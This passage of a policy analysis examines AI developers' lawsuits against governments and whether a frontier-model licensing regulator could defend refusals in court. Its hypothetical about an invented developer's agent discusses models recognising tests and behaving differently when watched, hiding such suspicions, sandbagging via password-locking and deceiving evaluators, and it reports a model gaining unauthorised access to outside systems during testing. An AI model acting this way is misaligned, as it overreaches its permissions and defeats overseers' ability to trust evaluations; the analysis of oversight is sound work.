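On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence for the prediction, since the full court rehears very few cases.

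Anthropic's lawsuits have so far removed the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the two designations. The other designation still bars Anthropic from the military purchases it covers. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even a complete victory wouldn't bring back its Pentagon contracts, because Lin accepted that the military may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

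### xAI and OpenAI

xAI's lawsuits were about state laws that applied to many companies. A California law that took effect at the start of 2026 makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued a few days earlier, arguing that the law would force it to speak and to give away trade secrets. In March a federal judge declined to suspend the law.

xAI did better in Colorado, which had passed a law requiring developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. The company sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. In May the state legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit probably helped but wasn't the main cause, since Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024 and the legislature had already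 postponed it once.

OpenAI has both complied with Italy's privacy authority and challenged it in court. In March 2023 the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in the country. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and the authority let the service return about four weeks after the order. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included training on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine in a Rome court, which suspended it and then annulled it in March 2026.

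| Restriction | Did the developer sue? | How long it took | Did the government change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | No | About 4 weeks | Yes, after OpenAI made changes |
| Italy's €15 million fine, 2024 | Yes | About 15 months | No, but a court annulled the fine |
| California's training-data law | Yes | Over 2 months to a first ruling | No |
| Pentagon designation, San Francisco case | Yes | 17 days to a temporary block, 5½ months to judgment | No, but the court struck it down |
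| Pentagon designation, D.C. Circuit case | Yes | 6½ months to a ruling, rehearing requested | No |
| Colorado's AI discrimination law | Yes | About 5 weeks | Yes, the legislature replaced the law |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, but a customer did | 18 days | Yes, after Anthropic made changes |

### Why some disputes reached a court

Money explains very little about when these companies sued. Anthropic could afford lawyers in June, since it was already paying them to fight the Pentagon. OpenAI was richer when it was fined than when it lost access to Italy in 2023, but it could have paid for a lawsuit then too.

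OpenAI and xAI have each negotiated with governments in some cases and sued in others. Each negotiated when officials had switched off a product over something the company could fix in a few weeks. A lawsuit would have taken longer. When OpenAI was fined, its service was still running and it had nothing to fix, so it could wait 15 months for a judge to rule. xAI also had time, because the Colorado and California laws it challenged hadn't taken effect when it sued.

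The Pentagon case doesn't fit as well, because Anthropic was losing business every day. But it had already tried talking for months, and the Pentagon wanted it to drop the two limits, the one thing it had decided not to do. Anthropic held that dropping them would betray its founding purpose. It also had better evidence for a lawsuit than in June, because the president and the defense secretary had publicly attacked its opinions, which is unusually helpful in proving retaliation.

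Whether companies that sue have reason to fear the regulator is harder to judge. Anthropic's lawsuits against one department didn't stop it from reaching a deal with another in 18 days, though Spencer Fane noticed that Lutnick had addressed his letter to a less prominent executive instead of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whom the administration had been attacking. The lawsuits may also have made the government more likely to target Anthropic. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. But it also asked OpenAI, which wasn't suing it, to stage the release of GPT-5.6.

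Seven disputes involving three developers are too few to support much broader conclusions, and some restrictions may never have become public. None of the seven was a lasting refusal to allow a model on the market because it was too dangerous, though the export order came closest. If the Commerce Department had rejected the new classifier and kept Fable 5 offline through the summer, negotiating would no longer have been the faster route, and Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to sue.

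## Would a regulator be able to refuse an AI developer that can afford to sue?

A regulator could probably refuse such a developer if developers needed approval before release and had to prove that their models were safe. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous and order it off the market would be much easier to deter. In both cases, the developer's money would matter less in court than in the months before the decision, when a large company can submit evidence faster than a small agency can check it. The regulator's main weakness would be that nobody has settled how safe a model has to be.

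### Money and staff

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a licensing agency for frontier models, so the fairest comparison is with the bodies that test models or enforce AI rules today. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An S-1 is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion.

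The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic earned $10 million every 80 minutes in the third quarter. CAISSI also has no permanent head. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

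The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). That would still leave them well short of the 160 supervisors that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

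The Federal Aviation Administration has more than 1,400 people certifying aircraft, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models. An AI regulator would need far fewer, because only a handful of companies can afford to train such models and few applications would be open at once. It could also make developers run most of the tests. But it would struggle to hire. Salvador cites a survey in which only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government.

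These comparisons make a lawsuit look more lopsided than it would be. In the United States, Justice Department lawyers normally defend the agency, and judges consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided, so a developer can't win by hiring more lawyers if the refusal letter is sound.

The imbalance matters earlier, while the regulator is still assembling the file. Suppose a developer submits 20 expert declarations, and a specialist needs two weeks to answer each one fully. Answering them all would occupy ten specialists, nearly a quarter of the EU's safety unit, for a month. If the regulator leaves some unanswered, that omission becomes the developer's best argument in court.

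A rich applicant may also get what it wants without suing, by influencing the regulator directly or through the White House. Salvador recalls that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement, while concealing what it knew about unsafe systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that CAISI's findings could be softened to suit the industry.

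### How safe is safe enough?

The FAA won't license a commercial space launch expected to cause more than 0.0001 casualties (one per 10,000 launches) from certain hazards, such as falling debris. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* (2024), which Salvador quotes, argues that approval regulation suits products with large samples and well-defined risks, and that frontier AI has neither.

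Salvador thinks it is even harder to write a list of requirements that together would show a model was ready for release. The FAA has thousands of such requirements for large airliners, including one that a flight attendant must be able to get into the cockpit if the pilots collapse. Regulators could write that rule because they could imagine the accident. With AI, they might miss a kind of harm that has never happened, or two safeguards might each pass their tests and then fail together.

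Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that, to survive the arbitrary-and-capricious test in court, an agency would have to support its licensing criteria with evidence, apply them consistently, and have a reasonable basis for finding that a model had failed. They expect the science to move so quickly that a measure of safety could look arbitrary at first and reasonable a few months later. The regulator would have to keep revising its criteria, and each time developers could claim, as e-cigarette makers did when they sued the FDA, that the agency had changed its position without saying so.

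The developer would also compare its model with those already on sale, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Mark and Scher consider a constitutional version of this argument, based on *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). In that case, a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before connecting her to the water supply, but asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue, although she belonged to no group that the law specially protects. Mark and Scher think a refused developer would be very unlikely to win this way. The ordinary argument, that an agency must explain why it treats similar cases differently, would be more dangerous to the regulator, because Honeywell won with it.

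Both sides would have credible experts. The developer's experts would know the model best because they built it, and many of the best outside researchers have worked for a developer or been funded by one. Vanda's jet-lag case showed how hard it is for a regulator to dismiss detailed expert testimony.

A new agency would also have more to lose from an early defeat than an established one, because the first ruling on a licensing law could decide how every later refusal works. Judges might even hold that the agency lacked the power to refuse. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing qualifies, and in 2025 they found that no American agency had that authority. Since *Loper Bright*,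 judges also don't defer to an agency's reading of its statute, although Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin warn in *After Chevron* (2024) against overstating that decision's significance. A carefully written statute would prevent most of these problems.

In the threshold model, officials would refuse Corran's drug only if its chance of causing serious harm was above 18.8%. If the agency's chance of losing in court were 50% instead of 30%, and a loss were three times as bad for it, the threshold would be 38%. But an agency that feared a disaster killing thousands of people would give much less weight to its own embarrassment.

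Mark and Scher leave open whether a refused developer could demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Owners rarely win such claims against safety rules. But a developer could claim billions, and even a small chance of paying that much could frighten an agency, or the politicians who fund it, more than an ordinary loss in court.

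### What the regulator has on its side

Courts defer most to regulators on predictions at the frontiers of science, and they would probably treat a forecast of what a new model will do in millions of conversations as that kind of prediction. The regulator would still have to respond to the developer's evidence.

The lack of a settled test also hurts a developer that has the burden of proof, but judges would lose patience with a regulator that could never say what evidence would satisfy it. Justice Alito came close to losing patience in the e-cigarette case.

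The developer's own documents would help the regulator too. Anthropic's S-1 has about 94 pages of risk factors, according to Nolan. The company disclosed there that its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing, and estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so not every warning is an admission. But a court would probably accept specific incidents and percentages as evidence, as one did with NicQuid's description of its own liquid.

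Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have good reason to behave well with the agency that will review those products. Salvador thinks the same applies to AI, because each year's best model is soon overtaken. He expects companies to try to evade the rules only in extraordinary circumstances. He notes that aircraft makers bring out new designs less often, which might explain why Boeing took the risk.

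However, wanting to keep a regulator's goodwill discourages lawsuits less than it discourages cheating, because a regulator may lawfully distrust a company that faked its test results but may not punish one for going to court. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and settled with the Commerce Department in June. The company may also see little point in keeping the regulator friendly if it expects to be out of the race by the time the next model is ready. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. A company that believes this would fight hard against a refusal that stopped it but not its rivals.

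Some developers have asked for a regulator of this kind. Salvador lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation, citing written answers they gave the Senate in 2023. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISSI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). By August OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and that month members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its test results.

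These statements would not bind the companies in a lawsuit. A company can easily support a power to block unsafe models while believing that its own are safe, as Anthropic did in June. Big developers may also like a licensing system because smaller rivals would find it harder to afford. Still, a developer that had called for the law would find it awkward to ask a court to strike it down, so it would probably challenge the particular refusal instead. That would be better for the regulator, because losing the case would overturn one decision rather than end its whole authority.

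### Would a win come too late?

Lawsuits over refusals usually take longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. Nostrum waited 17 months to learn that it had sued too early. Mowshowitz, discussing Anthropic's third quarter, mentions customers' complaints about the company's models Fable and three successive versions of Opus. On this view, the developer has no reason to sue, because nobody would still want the model by the time it won.

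That depends on what the court can do before it rules. Suppose a model would earn $20 million a day for nine months, or $5.4 billion in all, and a lawsuit takes 17 months. If the model needs a licence and has never been on sale, a stay would do as little for it as for Corran's tablet, and the lawsuit would be worth almost nothing because the nine months would be over before the court ruled.

Now suppose the regulator orders a model that is already on sale off the market. If a judge suspends the order after 17 days, as one did for Anthropic against the Pentagon, the developer can sell the model for another 253 days and earn about $5 billion, even if it eventually loses the case. Juul kept its e-cigarettes on sale for three years in this way. A 10% chance of such a stay is worth about $500 million, or 25 days of sales, which would pay for any team of lawyers. If the next model would earn money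 at the same rate, suing is worthwhile unless the developer expects the dispute to delay that model by more than 25 days.

So lawsuits are too slow to threaten a regulator that refuses to approve a model before release, but not one that orders a recall or suspension. They could also be fast enough under a licensing law that treated silence as approval. If officials had 90 days to object and a judge suspended their objection, the developer could argue that it was free to release the model.

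A licensing regulator would deal with both new applicants and existing licence holders, because developers update their models constantly and some licences would have to be withdrawn. Mark and Scher point to *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. A company that already has a licence is in a similar position, though the Court has let officials act before a hearing in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food. Someone who has never had a licence usually has a weaker claim to a hearing. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licences that lapse unless renewed, so that a company never acquires an indefinite right to one.

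A late win could also help a developer with later models, which is probably the best reason for a rich company to sue over a model it no longer wants to sell. If a court held that the regulator's test for deception was unreasonable, the developer could use the ruling for every model it built afterwards. The government might argue that the case became moot once the model was obsolete, but American courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for a ruling.

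### A model that may have noticed the tests

Pellow, an invented developer, wants a licence for an AI agent that manages companies' computer systems. The law lets the regulator license a model only if the developer provides "reasonable assurance" that it won't cause serious harm. Pellow's safety case rests on 6,000 simulated jobs in which the agent could have done something harmful, such as copying passwords or switching off a security log, but never did. Using the shortcut of dividing three by the number of clean tests, Pellow calculates with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful behaviour is below 1 in 2,000.

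The regulator's staff read the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked, and find that in 900 of the 6,000 jobs it remarked that the situation might be a test. They conclude that Pellow has shown how the agent behaves when it thinks somebody is checking, not how it would behave in a customer's network, so they refuse the licence. Salvador cites experiments that give this worry some basis. In some, helpful chatbots deliberately deceived their evaluators. In others, researchers "password-locked" a model so that it imitated a weaker one until somebody typed the password.

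Pellow asks the regulator to reconsider, and each side produces an expert.

| Pellow's expert | The regulator's expert |
|---|---|
| Leave out the 900 jobs. The other 5,100 were also clean, which puts the rate below 1 in 1,700. | A model can recognise a test without writing it down. If it recognised 95% of them, only 300 jobs count, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. |
| We found the internal signal that tracks whether the agent thinks it is in a test, and suppressed it in another 1,000 jobs. The agent still did nothing harmful. | Other signals may carry the same information. Even if none do, 1,000 clean jobs only put the rate below about 1 in 330. |
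| Nobody has seen this agent misbehave when it thought it was unobserved. The same doubt could be raised about any capable model. | Pellow designed the tests and has the burden of proof. It could have built them from records of real jobs, which are harder to recognise. |

The evidence in the file isn't enough to settle most of this. The 95% in the first row is a guess, and so is Pellow's assumption that the agent always writes down its suspicions. Pellow's last point is its best, because an objection that applies to every capable model would turn the licensing law into a ban. The regulator's answer to that point is the most useful sentence in the table because it gives Pellow a next step.

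If the regulator had written all this down, the refusal would probably survive under the general standard of "reasonable assurance". The court would ask whether a reasonable official could have been left in doubt. The 900 remarks are real evidence for such doubt, and Pellow has the burden. If the letter had said only that the agent "may have recognised the tests", without counting the remarks or mentioning the suppression experiment, Pellow would probably win and the regulator would have to decide again.

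If the law entitled applicants to a hearing, as American drug law does, the regulator would have to hold one. A general standard and detailed evidence from two experts would create the kind of dispute that entitled Vanda to a hearing. The regulator could still win, but its staff would have to face cross-examination.

Now suppose the regulator had published a precise rule a year earlier, after consulting on it. An applicant must submit at least 3,000 test runs, and an approved monitoring program must find signs that the model suspected a test in no more than 2% of them. Pellow's figure is 15%, so its application fails. The regulator could refuse it without a hearing, as the FDA can when an application fails a precise requirement. Pellow could still argue that the rule was unreasonable, but the regulator would have defended the 2% limit in advance, with time to gather evidence for it.

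The same precise rule that makes it easy to refuse a model that fails also makes it hard to refuse one that passes, however worried the officials are. Pellow could train the agent to stop speculating about tests and apply again with a figure of 1%. The agent might have stopped noticing the tests, or it might only have stopped mentioning them. Even if the regulator's expert suspected the second, Pellow would have met the rule, and a court would quickly overturn a refusal that contradicted it.

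If there is specific evidence that a model's results are misleading, the regulator could keep the power to refuse it even though it passes. For example, the regulator might find that Pellow had rewarded the agent during training for leaving out such remarks. If it refused on that ground, the court would again have to apply a general standard and hear experts on both sides, but the regulator would have concrete evidence to present.

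### Making a refusal stand up

Putting the burden of proof on the applicant would help the regulator most. Suppose the evidence is inconclusive for 20 models, three of which are dangerous. If applicants must prove their models safe, the regulator will refuse all 20, stopping three dangerous releases but wrongly refusing 17 developers. If the regulator must prove them dangerous, it will have to let all 20 through. The first rule is better if a dangerous release does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, which seems likely for catastrophic risks and much less likely for ordinary ones.

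A court might not allow a rule that puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Mark and Scher recommend that, if the First Amendment protects AI software or its output, the law should make the government justify each refusal, as film censors had to after *Freedman*. They think licensing could survive on those terms, and that a court might not require the government to justify refusals if it saw the safety tests as neutral about content. But relying on the applicant's burden alone would be risky, so Congress could add a second test to the statute that also lets the regulator refuse a model by showing that it is probably dangerous.

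Published criteria protect refusals too, but they take so long to write that Pellow's 2% rule could be out of date before it took effect. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before publication and up to 90 more after public comment, which lasts 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complicated rule. Together these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting drafting. Under a separate law on government paperwork, getting permission to demand the same information from ten or more companies can take 208 days before the White House budget office begins its 60-day review.

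Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these procedural requirements. Agencies can already skip public comment when they have "good cause". In 2004 the D.C. Circuit let aviation and security officials do so for rules that barred people who posed a security risk from holding pilots' certificates, even though the officials had issued the rules more than a year after the attacks of September 11. But judges read the exception narrowly, and one blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because officials had misused it. An explicit exemption would be safer for the regulator, but nobody outside the agency would check the criteria before they kept a model off the market, and a bad threshold would affect every applicant at once.

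Salvador's proposal avoids some of the delay. While a model was still in training, the regulator would set its requirements and the developer would plan a test for each one. A developer that had agreed to the tests would find it hard to complain later that it hadn't been told what to prove. However, the company with the most engineers involved would have the most influence over the tests. Developers might also get different terms, and then sue over the difference.

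The regulator should answer each of the developer's experts in writing, as the FDA failed to do with Vanda's, because judges can act on a single gap. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule before any court had decided whether it was lawful, because the EPA probably hadn't properly answered one objection. Writing these answers mostly takes specialists' time, and a regulator without enough of it may approve a doubtful model because nobody was free to finish the letter. The regulator would also have trouble using some of its best evidence. Salvador counts a private store of results from earlier models as one of the regulator's advantages, but those results are other companies' trade secrets. If the regulator relied on them, Pellow would say that it couldn't reply to evidence it wasn't allowed to see.

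A fast hearing before specialists would give a wrongly refused developer a remedy while its model was still worth selling. The law could set a 60-day deadline, the same as the NTSB has for pilots' emergency appeals. Of all these measures, only the hearing would clearly make wrongful refusals easier to correct. Like any tribunal with real power, it would also overturn some correct refusals. Finding judges would be hard, since few people understand these models and have no ties to a developer or its rivals. The EU lost the Hopveus case because one expert had a conflict of interest. A short deadline also favours the side with more staff. Pellow could put 50 engineers on the case for two months, while a regulator the size of the EU's safety unit would have to stop almost all its other work.

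Congress could write into the law that a lawsuit doesn't suspend a refusal or a recall, as is already the case for drug refusals. The rule would keep a dangerous model off the market during the lawsuit and remove the developer's main reason to sue over a recall. But it would be very hard on a developer that was in the right. If a model would sell for nine months and the case takes six, the developer loses two-thirds of its sales, and in the United States nobody compensates it. Customers lose the model too. Judges should still be able to suspend a refusal that looks plainly unlawful, even though that keeps some of the incentive to sue.

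The last measure is money for lawyers and the scientists who would work with them. The regulator could charge fees, which supply just over half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. A fee of 0.1% on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised nearly $17 million, more than CAISSI gets in a year. But fees would make the regulator depend on companies it might need to refuse, and it might hesitate to put a big payer out of business. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fee in the statute and charging it whether or not the model was approved.

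A regulator's good lawyers will defend a bad refusal as readily as a good one. If the applicant also bears the burden of proof, courts defer to the regulator, and suing does not automatically suspend the refusal, a mistaken refusal would be very hard to reverse within a model's lifetime. Good lawyers would also protect an official who refused a licence to punish a company for its politics. Officials' public attacks helped Anthropic prove retaliation in its California case, but a more discreet official could cite the risk that the model had recognised it was being tested.
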